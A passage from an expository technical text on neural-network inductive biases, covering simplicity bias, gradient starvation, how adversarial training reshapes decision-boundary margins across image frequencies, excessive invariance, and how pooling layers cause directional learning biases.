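Networks can also rely on a less predictive feature when a more predictive one is available. In another dataset, each seven-band feature predicted every label, while the linear feature could predict at most 95 per cent, because a tenth of the points lay in a band where it carried no information. Fully connected networks still relied on the linear feature and reached only about 95 per cent test accuracy, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

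All this agrees with the MLP's behaviour above ε = 0.5 and contradicts its behaviour below 0.2, where it ignored the simplest feature in favour of one that needs eleven cuts. The two sets of data differ in the relative size of the features:

| Data | Simpler feature: cuts, distance to nearest points | More complex feature: cuts, distance to nearest points | Feature used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature data, ε = 0.2 or less | 1 cut, 0.2 or less | 11 cuts, 5 | More complex |
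| Two-feature data, ε just above 0.5 | 1 cut, about 0.5 | 11 cuts, 5 | Simpler |
| Shah and colleagues, linear and five-band | 1 cut, 0.1 | 4 cuts, 0.1 | Simpler |
| Shah and colleagues, five-band and seven-band | 4 cuts, 0.1 | 6 cuts, 0.1 | Simpler |

Shah and colleagues gave every feature the same range and the same gap between classes, so only complexity could determine which one the network used. In the two-feature data, the network still used the simple feature when its margin was ten times smaller than the complex feature's, but used the complex one when the simple feature's margin was twenty-five times smaller. A large enough difference in margin can therefore outweigh a strong bias towards simple features.

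None of these datasets separates a preference for simple features from the preference for straight paths. In each one, the simplest feature also splits each class into the fewest bands, so it lets more pairs of points connect directly.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a network with one hidden layer. After training, its weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on a three-band coordinate by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend the theory to linearly separable data with any number of more complex features, and conclude that a one-hidden-layer network depends mainly on the linear direction. This conclusion cannot hold for every deeper network and every size of feature, because the two-feature data are linearly separable even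 at ε = 0.1.

### What can make a simple feature lose

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes a mechanism by which a network uses one feature and ignores the others. It starts with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. A two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When a slight shift opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

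The loss can keep a network that has learned one feature from learning much about a second. Logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the network's output in favour of the correct label. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5, so once one feature has raised m to 5, the example's gradient is about 75 times smaller and does little to teach the network a second feature. *Gradient Starvation* proves, for a linearised network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature weakens the network's final response to the other.

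Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits restored the curved boundary and its wide margin. Starting weights also matter. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that on data like those of Shah and colleagues, normal initial weights led to a nearly linear boundary with a narrow margin, while a special initialisation led to a wider one. Shah and colleagues took a network that already relied on seven-band features and trained it on data that included a linear feature. The network started using the linear feature but did not entirely drop the seven-band ones.

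If the first feature to fit the data keeps a network from learning the others, the choice depends on which feature the network learns fastest, and that depends on the feature's size as well as its simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of size by using two features that a single cut could separate equally easily. One predicted 90 per cent of labels, while the other predicted 85 per cent but was 64 times larger in the input. Networks relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear models. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 likewise favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

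The alternating feature in the two-feature data has an advantage in size, with a standard deviation of about 34 compared with 0.5 for the linear feature at the switch. Gradient descent can also start learning it easily, because its design gives the two classes different averages along u₂ (−10 and 0). After one gradient step from zero, a linear classifier's weight on u₂ is ten times its weight on u₁ at ε = 0.5, and twenty-five times at ε = 0.2. It is therefore plausible that the MLP learns the alternating feature first when ε is small, though nobody has reported the order.

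Noise makes a faint linear feature even harder to learn. If we ignore u₂ and take the same single step on N points, the linear feature contributes Nε² to the output for a new point, and the 98 noise directions contribute random errors of typical size √(98N). With N = 10,000, the ratio of signal to error is about 0.4 at ε = 0.2 and 2.5 at ε = 0.5, so about 34 per cent of new points would get the wrong label in the first case and 0.6 per cent in the second. The MLP's switch falls in the same range, but this may be a coincidence, since the MLP takes many steps and can also use u₂. Training on more data would test this explanation, because if noise sets the threshold, sixteen times as much data should halve it. The straight-path conjecture gives no reason to expect this.

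Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also make the choice depend on the amount of data. They model a network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of its training labels. The cost of a rule is

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of examples, and D the average number of extra bits per label caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per label. The simple rule is cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the complex one beyond that. On altered MNIST images in which digit shape, colour and a small watermark all hinted at the label, the features that networks used followed the sequence that this formula predicts.

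The formula fits the results of Shah and colleagues less easily. In their data with the unreliable linear feature, that feature predicts one label in ten no better than a coin toss, so relying on it adds 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. A seven-band rule needs 50 numbers for its direction and six for its thresholds. Even at 32 bits each, these take only about 1,800 bits, so an ideal compressor would have switched to that rule. Marty and colleagues measure a rule's complexity by how hard it is for the particular learner, which could make the seven-band rule more complex. The two-feature data below ε = 0.2 would need the same allowance. Both features there predict every label, so D is zero for both, and the network should use the one-cut rule at any N unless a faint direction is hard to learn.

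A network that relies on one feature for its final answer may still have learned something about the others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the joined images of digits and vehicles again and finds that networks can attend to the vehicle half when the analysis treats the network's highest-ranked components as its most important features.

### Moving 100 training images

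To test whether small shifts also matter on real data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that classified 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They picked 100 of the 50,000 training images at random and used DeepFool to push each one just across the decision boundary. They then replaced the 100 originals with the shifted images, kept the same labels and continued training. Test accuracy stayed at 90 per cent.

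The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. The boundary changed far less around 1,000 training images that the researchers had left alone. Changing 0.2 per cent of the training set was therefore enough to reshape the boundary locally.

The boundary had to move somewhat, because a shifted image starts on the wrong side and the network can fit its label only by moving the boundary past it. But the boundary moved much further than this required. A control with random shifts of the same length would help separate the effect of the shifts' direction from that of the extra training. The experiment also measures the margin along the shift, whereas the striking result in the two-feature data was a change in a perpendicular direction.

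Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this sensitivity to that of a support vector machine, a classifier that chooses the boundary with the largest margin. The position of that boundary depends only on the training points closest to it, called the support vectors. They point out that a deep network does not maximise its margin in input space, so the points that determine its boundary need not be the closest and are much harder to identify.

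The experiment shows that moving these 100 images can move the network's boundary, but not that the boundary depended on them in their original positions, as it would on support vectors. Pushing an ordinary point across the boundary of a support vector machine would turn it into a support vector, even if it had played no part before. The ResNet-18 also changed mainly around the images that had moved, whereas a new support vector in a linear support vector machine shifts or tilts one flat boundary and so changes the margins of points everywhere.

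## What does adversarial training do to the distance in each direction?

In the last experiment, moving 100 training images made the boundary retreat from them. Adversarial training moves every training image, and works out a new move each time it uses the image. It looks for the network weights that achieve

min (over weights) of the average of max (over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) of loss(x + δ, y),

where x is a training image, y is its label, and the radius ε limits the length of the shift δ. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training steps take care of the outer minimum.

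Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks this way, and also used a ready-made adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 2 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 2 | 99.53% | 98.89% | 80.26% |
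| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 1 | 89.39% | 73.76% | 50.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1 | 90.05% | 82.20% | 52.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 1 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The DenseNet-121 lost ten percentage points of accuracy on clean images and the ImageNet network lost 18. But the DenseNet-121 still classified more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, whereas Paiton and colleagues could change an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's classification of all 100 of their images with perturbations half as long.

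Adversarial training increased the margins across the whole spectrum, and on all three datasets it increased them most along the fine patterns. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gives nearly even margins, adversarial training left the boundary much farther away along the fine patterns than along the coarse ones.

This is surprising for two reasons. On ImageNet, the ordinary network's margin along the fine patterns was already much longer than the shifts used in training, so those shifts seem too short to matter there. And when the researchers recorded the shifts during the DenseNet-121's training on CIFAR-10, nearly all their energy was in the low frequencies throughout, which correspond to coarse patterns, even though the boundary moved most along fine ones.

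Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that adversarial shifts hide some discriminative features from the network, which then becomes invariant to them. They compare this to the two-feature experiment, where a small change along one direction removed the boundaries along another. The comparison is loose, because that change pulled the classes apart and gave the network an easier feature to use, whereas adversarial shifts push the classes together along the features the network already uses.

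The researchers measured the margins and the shifts. They inferred that adversarial training hides features from the network, but they did not identify a particular feature and observe the network drop it.

### The same effect in a linear classifier

A linear classifier can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, two coordinates are equally informative. The strong one has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the faint one has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary training gives the strong coordinate a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 10.

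The worst shift of length ε points opposite to the weight vector w. It moves each class centre from μ to μ − δ, where δ is parallel to w, so training converges to weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ − δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix. Solving these two conditions jointly gives the following results, with margins measured from a class centre.

| Radius ε | Weights (strong, faint) | Share of the shift's energy along the faint coordinate | Margin along the strong coordinate | Margin along the faint coordinate | Accuracy on unshifted points |
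|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 10 | no shift | 2 | 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.95, 1.52 | 72% | 1.16 | 0.72 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.82, 0.45 | 23% | 1.05 | 1.94 | 85% |

At a radius of 0.2, more than three quarters of the shift's energy is along the strong coordinate. Yet the margin along the faint coordinate has grown almost tenfold, an increase much larger than the length of the shift, and accuracy has fallen.

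A shift of 0.2 can reverse the faint feature, whose class means are only 0.1 from the midpoint. If the classifier put a large weight on that feature, the attack would put more of its energy into that direction, so training keeps the weight small. A small weight produces both a long margin and little attack energy in that direction, so the two observations on CIFAR-10 are more compatible than they seem.

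This supports the idea that adversarial training makes some features useless to the network, without assuming that deep networks are especially sensitive to small shifts. However, the example's margin along the strong coordinate shrank, whereas the networks' measured margins grew in the coarse blocks too. Each block of DCT patterns probably contains both strong and faint features.

The linear case also partly explains the ImageNet puzzle. The grid of patterns divides into 196 perpendicular blocks of 16 × 16, and their values of 1/margin² add up to 1/distance² for the whole grid. If every block had a margin of 42, the distance to the boundary would be 42/√196, or 3. A block can therefore contribute to a successful attack even when its margin is far longer than the training radius, which gives a reason for training to lengthen that margin further.

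Some of the measured increase could also come from DeepFool missing closer points on the boundary. This is most likely in directions where the network barely responds, such as the fine patterns after adversarial training.

### Flipping the images and the attack

Another possible reason that adversarially trained networks rely less on the fine patterns is that convolutional networks have difficulty using them robustly, whatever the data contain. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by repeating adversarial training on the frequency-flipped images.

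The attack also had to account for the flipping. Flipping doesn't change the length of a shift, but the valid pixel range applies to the original image. At each step, the researchers therefore converted the shifted image back to its original form to enforce that range. They alternated between enforcing the pixel range and the limit on the shift's length five times, which gave a shift that approximately satisfied both. This gave the attack essentially the same options as on the original images.

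The margins flipped on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and this time the flip on CIFAR-10 was clear. The training shifts also flipped, with nearly all their energy in the high frequencies. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always move the boundary farther away along fine patterns.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, flipped | Under attack, original | Under attack, flipped |
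|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 98.32% | 98.29% | 76.01% | 74.68% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 98.89% | 98.75% | 80.26% | 81.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 73.76% | 71.39% | 50.15% | 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.20% | 73.64% | 52.38% | 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 82.90% | 78.32% | 54.86% | 42.32% |

Flipping CIFAR-10 lowered each network's accuracy by at most two points with ordinary training, but it lowered accuracy under attack by 12 to 15 points with adversarial training. A learner without directional preferences would have lost no accuracy. Part of the drop under attack may come from the approximate projection and from training settings that the researchers did not tune for flipped images. But the drop is large and appears in all three architectures, which suggests that a distant boundary is harder for these networks to build when the robust features are fine patterns.

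### Which features stop growing

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give a step-by-step theory of how a two-layer convolutional network drops features. They divide each input into patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, of size α, and many contain a faint one, of size β. The attack is large enough to erase the faint features but not the strong ones.

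Let A be a filter's weight on the strong feature and B its weight on the faint one. Early in ordinary training, A grows at a rate proportional to A² times the sum of α³ over the strong patches, and B grows at a rate proportional to B² times the sum of β³ over the faint patches. Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger, so the network learns the faint features first. Once it fits the training data with them, the loss gradient shrinks and A stays smaller than B.

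Adversarial training multiplies the contribution of each strong patch by (1 − s/α)³ and that of each faint patch by (1 − s/β)³, where s is the size of the shift along the feature. The shift grows with the weight on the feature until it reaches ε or erases the feature. The network stops learning a faint feature because its factor falls to zero, but it keeps learning a strong feature, whose factor never falls below (1 − ε/α)³.

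In the paper's simulation, each input had one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 faint ones with β = 1, and ε was 1.2. Without an attack, the sums are 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the faint one. At full attack, they fall to about 0.5 and zero. The network first learned mainly the faint features, and it classified clean data perfectly but got every attacked input wrong. At around epoch 150, the faint features stopped growing, and the strong features and the accuracy under attack began to rise.

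Li and Li rebuilt images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN using the internal features of an ordinary network, and again using those of an adversarially trained one. They then trained new networks and tracked how accurately these classified each set of rebuilt images. Ordinary training mainly improved accuracy on the images rebuilt from the ordinary network, while adversarial training limited that improvement and raised accuracy on the images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network. The test is partly circular, because the latter images contain whatever an adversarially trained network responds to.

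The theory does not fit the CIFAR-10 recordings perfectly. It predicts that the network starts to learn the faint features and that the attack then targets them. If those features were fine patterns, the training shifts should have contained high frequencies at some stage, but they had hardly any. This may be because Li and Li's attack can change every patch by up to ε, whereas the CIFAR-10 attack has a limit on total length, so a larger change to one pattern leaves less for the others. Their proof also uses a one-step attack and perpendicular features.

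Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a small network to compress 100 features, all known in advance, into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Thirty features were strong, with a scale of 6, and 70 were faint, with a scale of 0.2. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity tested (the share of features that are zero in a typical input). Under ordinary training, it kept all 100 at two of those levels. However, the network had to reconstruct its input, not classify it, and the loss was squared error. An error of the same relative size adds 900 times less to that loss for a faint feature than for a strong one, so the network could drop the faint features with little increase in loss.

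If the shifts hide useful features, the network should be able to learn those features again when the shifts avoid them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) proposes a training method that forbids shifts to the parts of an image most important for its class, so that the network can still learn some non-robust features there. According to its title, the method improves clean accuracy, as the hiding account predicts.

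*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the same kind of theory to adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a robust teacher. It explains why a highly robust teacher can fail to make its student more robust.

### Measuring sensitivity with noise

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured directional sensitivity without searching for the boundary. They added one Fourier wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, giving each wave a length of 4 and a random sign in each colour channel. They then plotted the error rate for every wave as a Fourier heat map. The method uses no gradients, so weak gradients cannot distort the results.

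A normally trained Wide ResNet made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained one was far more robust at the higher frequencies, which agrees with the margin curves, but less robust at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues added random noise of length 8 confined to a 3 × 3 square of the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

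This is consistent with the longer margins in the coarse blocks, because the loss affects only a handful of the lowest frequencies, while the coarsest CIFAR-10 block contains 64 patterns per colour channel. A heat map also records errors at a fixed length, including errors the network makes without any noise, and the adversarially trained network made more of those. Still, the linear example suggests that some of the loss is real, because the classifier relies more on the strong feature and its margin there shrinks.

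Everyday image damage gave similar results:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Altered contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |

Blur mainly affects fine patterns, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect coarse ones. The fog result is the clearest evidence of a loss at low frequencies, because accuracy fell by 17 points, about twice as much as on clean images. Accuracy fell less on images with altered contrast than on clean images, so we can conclude little from that result.

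Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images with random Gaussian noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies and doesn't target any feature. Its heat map resembled that of the adversarially trained network, with more robustness at high frequencies and less at the lowest. The pattern therefore doesn't require an attack that targets particular features. Noise that is large compared with a faint feature has much the same effect. In the two-coordinate example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both coordinates reduces the weight on the faint one from 10 to 2, but barely changes the weight on the strong one.

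Attacks on adversarially trained networks also depend on coarser patterns. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* removed the high frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images and then gradually restored them. The accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks rose to about 40 per cent, then fell to zero as the finest patterns returned. Adversarially trained versions did not have this late drop, and they already classified attacked images less accurately than clean ones when only low and middle frequencies were present.

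*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that, for vision transformers on ImageNet, attacks on an ordinary model relied more on middle frequencies than attacks on an adversarially trained one. The paper scales each attack spectrum to its own maximum, so the comparison shows which frequencies the attacks concentrate on but not how far away the boundary is.

The shift towards low frequencies may accompany robustness without causing much of it. In the networks that Shao and colleagues trained to imitate the visual cortex, robustness also rose as the share of attack energy between 56 and 112 cycles per image fell (rank correlation −0.81). But steering ordinary networks towards low-frequency patterns had improved robustness only modestly.

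One set of measurements seems to show the opposite. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort greyscale ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. They reduced the contrast to 20 per cent, added noise in one frequency band at a time, and measured how much noise in each band cut accuracy to 50 per cent. The bands where a little noise was enough to do this make up the person's or network's channel.

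The human channel was one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency was double its lowest. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 to 5.98 octaves, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest. In a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in their training radius, from 0 to 5, the channel widened as robustness increased. So adversarial training made the networks vulnerable to noise over a wider range of frequencies.

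The low contrast may be partly responsible. If adversarial training makes a network worse at recognising faint pictures, its accuracy starts closer to the 50 per cent threshold, and a little noise in almost any band will push it below. Its channel would then look wider even if its relative sensitivity to fine patterns had fallen. Consistent with this, the more robust networks were also more sensitive to noise at their peak frequency. Because the channels are centred on low frequencies, Subramanian and colleagues say their results broadly agree with earlier evidence that robust networks rely on those frequencies. They add that a quantitative comparison remains to be done.

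### When the boundary is too far away

A longer margin in a given direction is an improvement only if moving an image that far leaves its true class the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied excessive invariance, the opposite of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change alters an image's true class but not the network's prediction.

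They took 100 MNIST test digits and looked for small changes that would turn each one into a different digit. For each digit, an algorithm found a similar image from another class, aligned the two and copied over part or all of the difference. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit. The last three columns of the table show how often each network agreed with the people on the successfully changed images.

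| Change | Successful | Undefended network | Trained with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | Trained with changes of length up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 19% |

Each row uses only a few dozen images, but the undefended network's labels matched people's most often in all three. The network in the last column was trained with the same radius as the MNIST networks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. The changes in the first row typically affected 25 pixels, so their length could reach 5 if each pixel went from black to white. The last column's network therefore often kept its label after meaningful changes much larger than its training radius, just as the measured margins grew by more than the training shifts.

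Training with a larger limit on pixel changes made the problem worse, but even networks trained with a limit below 0.1 per pixel did worse than an undefended one. A mathematical guarantee does not help either. One network was proven to keep the correct MNIST label for at least 87 per cent of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network agreed with the human labels on only 12 per cent of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of that size alters the true class.

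Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST leaves out most ambiguous images. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such datasets contain overly robust features, which predict the label and resist large changes but do not define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, though people don't recognise an 8 that way.

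A simple model shows how adversarial training can favour the wrong feature. The first feature is ±0.5 and defines the class. The second is ±1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands changes of up to 0.99 in every feature, but a change of just over 0.5 in the first changes the true class. Adversarial training with a radius between 0.5 and 0.99 therefore favours the second feature.

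The risk is harder to assess for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, using a change of length 19, over six times the radius of 3 used to train the ImageNet network above. But a network's margins can be much longer than its training radius in some directions. On CIFAR-10, some defences are designed to resist changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, which can be enough to turn an image of one class into another.

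When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and moved the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people somewhat more often. Those trained with a large radius still did worse than an undefended network.

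## Why do some architectures fail on a simple task when the signal lies in the wrong direction?

Networks lost accuracy on frequency-flipped images, which suggests that their architectures favour some directions. But photographs contain many features at once, so flipping them doesn't show how well a network learns from each direction separately. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* measured this using artificial data with a single feature, placed in a chosen direction.

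### The same task in a thousand directions

Each data point is a 32 × 32 image with one value per pixel, so it has 1,024 dimensions. It has the form

x = εyv + w,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a direction of length 1, and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v. There is no noise along v itself, so a flat boundary perpendicular to v separates the classes perfectly. In the main experiment, ε was 1 and σ was 3. The class centres are then 2 apart, while the noise in a typical image has a length of about 96.

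The researchers took v from the discrete Fourier transform, combining its complex-valued waves into ordinary cosine and sine patterns to get 1,024 perpendicular directions. For each direction, they generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test images and trained a new network. The datasets are rotated versions of the same task, with the same signal, noise and typical distances, so any systematic difference in accuracy must come from the architecture or the training method.

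Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly for every direction v. LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did well only for some directions, and DenseNet-121, despite its size, for only a few. The frequencies at which the networks did well differed between architectures, and accuracy did not always fall as frequency rose. All the networks except LeNet still fitted nearly 100 per cent of the training images, and where they failed on the test images, they had used the noise in the training images to memorise them.

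Logistic regression has to use v to fit the 10,000 training points, because a linear classifier with 1,024 weights can typically fit arbitrary labels on only about 2,000. A deep network can fit arbitrary labels on far more points. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) derives conditions under which a small convolutional network mainly learns the signal or mainly memorises noise, with a sharp transition between the two. The outcome depends on the number of examples, the strength of the signal, the level of noise and the dimension. All four are the same for every v, so they may explain why memorisation is possible, but not why it happens only for some directions.

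These failures are a clear exception to the claim that networks build boundaries only along discriminative features. Only v carries information about the class, so a network that does poorly on the test images has fitted its boundary largely to noise. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, found the same kind of failure on a task with a curved boundary. When the two classes formed concentric circles in a plane, a ResNet-18 separated them for some orientations of the plane, but for others it missed part of the signal and fitted noise instead.

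Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- With no noise, every network except LeNet generalised in all directions. LeNet still failed in a few, and all the networks did worse as the noise increased.
- With σ at 0.5, training took much longer to reach a small loss in some directions than in others. The direction therefore affects the speed of learning as well as the final accuracy.
- When v came from a random basis, the two networks tested had about the same accuracy in most directions. As with the margins, a random basis hides the differences.
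- With enough training images, a ResNet-18 generalised perfectly in every direction tested. (Here the directions came from the network itself, by a method described in the next section.)

The researchers trained for 20 epochs with little tuning and no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Weight decay can shrink a network's sensitivity to noise, so some of the failures might be milder with it. But the settings were the same for every direction, so they do not by themselves favour one frequency over another.

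### Removing the pooling layers

The researchers tested whether the convolutional networks failed because they were large enough to memorise the training images. They removed all the pooling layers, which increases a network's capacity, and adjusted the fully connected layers to fit. Accuracy improved and became roughly even across frequencies, which suggests that excess capacity did not cause the failure.

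An MLP with three hidden layers of 500 units is further evidence that excess capacity, which makes memorisation possible, isn't enough to cause it. The network has about a million weights, or a hundred for each training image, but it generalised perfectly in every direction tested.

The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of pooling, because the fully connected layers changed too. But the result is what we would expect if pooling were a major source of the directional bias. The researchers propose that pooling could cause this bias by destroying information in some directions, and by making some directions slower to learn even when the information survives.

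### How pooling merges frequencies

A layer that averages pairs of values first replaces each value with the average of that value and its neighbour, then keeps only every second result.

The second step makes some different waves identical, which engineers call aliasing. In a row of D values, a wave that completes ℓ cycles has phase 2πℓn/D at position n. A wave with ℓ + D/2 cycles has an extra phase of πn. At the even positions, n = 2m, the extra phase is 2πm, a whole number of turns, so the two waves have the same values there. If the layer keeps only those positions, later layers receive the same values for both waves.

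Before the two waves merge, the averaging step multiplies the size of the first by |cos(πℓ/D)| and that of the second by |sin(πℓ/D)|. Coarse waves keep almost all of their size because their neighbouring values are similar, while a wave that alternates in sign at every position averages to zero.

The same thing happens when a layer keeps one value in S, except that S waves merge into one. Write x̂[t] for the input's Fourier coefficient at frequency t, m̂[t] for the factor by which averaging multiplies it, and M for D/S. The output's coefficient is

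ẑ[t] = (1/√S) Σ m̂[t + kM] x̂[t + kM],

with the sum running over k = 0, 1, …, S − 1 and frequencies wrapping round at D. In an image, pooling over 2 × 2 squares merges waves both vertically and horizontally, so four waves become one.

If the signal is at frequency ℓ, the other S − 1 waves that merge with it contain only noise. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* uses this to limit how well any classifier can do after pooling. The best possible accuracy is

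Φ( (√2ε / 2σ) γ(ℓ) ), where γ²(ℓ) = S|m̂[ℓ]|² / Σ |m̂[ℓ + kM]|²,

and the sum now runs over k = 1, …, S − 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The factor γ is a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how much of the signal's frequency passes through the averaging step with how much passes from the frequencies that merge with it.

For pairs, S is 2 and the squared factors are cos²(πℓ/D) and sin²(πℓ/D), so γ² = 2cot²(πℓ/D) and the best accuracy simplifies to Φ((ε/σ)cot(πℓ/D)). The table shows some values for ε = 1.

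| Frequency ℓ | Pixels per wave | Energy left after averaging | Best accuracy, σ = 1 | Best accuracy, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D/16 | 16 | 96% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| D/8 | 8 | 85% | 99% | 79% |
| D/4 | 4 | 50% | 84% | 63% |
| 3D/8 | 2.7 | 15% | 66% | 55% |
| D/2 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Without pooling, the best possible accuracy would be 100 per cent in every row. A single layer that averages pairs reduces it to chance at the finest frequency but hardly changes it at the coarsest.

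The paper's main text gives the constant as √2ε/2σ, as above, but its appendix restates the theorem with ε/2σ, which would give 96, 76 and 62 per cent in the middle three rows for σ = 1. A direct calculation for pairs agrees with the main text. For larger S, the main text's formula gives too high a value because the proof divides the noise by S but not the signal. The number inside Φ should be smaller by a factor of √(S/2). Neither error changes which frequencies are affected most.

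When a network pools more than once, accuracy may not fall steadily as frequency rises. Averaging pairs twice in a row is the same as averaging blocks of four. This completely removes waves at frequencies D/4 and D/2, but leaves about 7 per cent of the energy of a wave at 3D/8, which lies between them. Stacked pooling layers can therefore produce bands of easy and hard frequencies, though the actual networks also have convolutions and nonlinear steps between the pooling layers.

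### A convolution can prevent the loss

The theorem describes pooling applied directly to the input. In a convolutional network, other layers come before the pooling, and the right filter can protect the signal. Suppose the signal is a wave with a period of four pixels, and the noise includes the same wave shifted by one pixel. The filter subtracts the next value from each value, wrapping around at the end.

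| Step | Signal wave | Noise wave |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| Average pairs directly | ½, −½ | ½, −½ |
| Apply the filter instead | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Then average pairs | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Direct averaging makes the signal and noise identical, so accuracy at D/4 cannot exceed 84 per cent when σ is 1. Applying the filter before averaging removes the noise, and the task can again be solved perfectly. Linear filters of this kind can make the task solvable at every frequency except those that averaging removes entirely, such as D/2 when averaging pairs.

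Loss of information is therefore not inevitable, and it does not seem to explain ResNet-18's failures. With enough training images, the network generalised perfectly in every direction tested, which would have been impossible if pooling had destroyed the signal. Information loss is a more plausible explanation for LeNet, which failed in a few directions even without noise, although 20 epochs may have been too few for it to learn in those directions.

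### Slow learning where the filter is weak

If a suitable filter exists, training still has to find it. The researchers studied this step with a simplified linear network that works directly on Fourier coefficients:

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x).

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The vector φ contains one adjustable weight per frequency and stands in for a long stack of convolutions. The fixed vector m is the response of the averaging step, A merges frequencies as described above, and θ contains the weights of the final layer. The data have a signal of size ε at frequency ℓ and equal noise at all frequencies.

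The best accuracy this network can reach does not depend on ℓ, provided m[ℓ] is not zero. It can set φ[ℓ] to 1/m[ℓ] to make up for the weak response, and set φ to zero at every other frequency. So the model need not lose information, and any remaining preference must come from training.

The slope of the output with respect to φ[t] is proportional to m[t]x[t]. With a squared-error loss, the curvature of the loss along φ[t] is proportional to the square of that slope. Averaged over the data and the random weights in θ, it has two parts:

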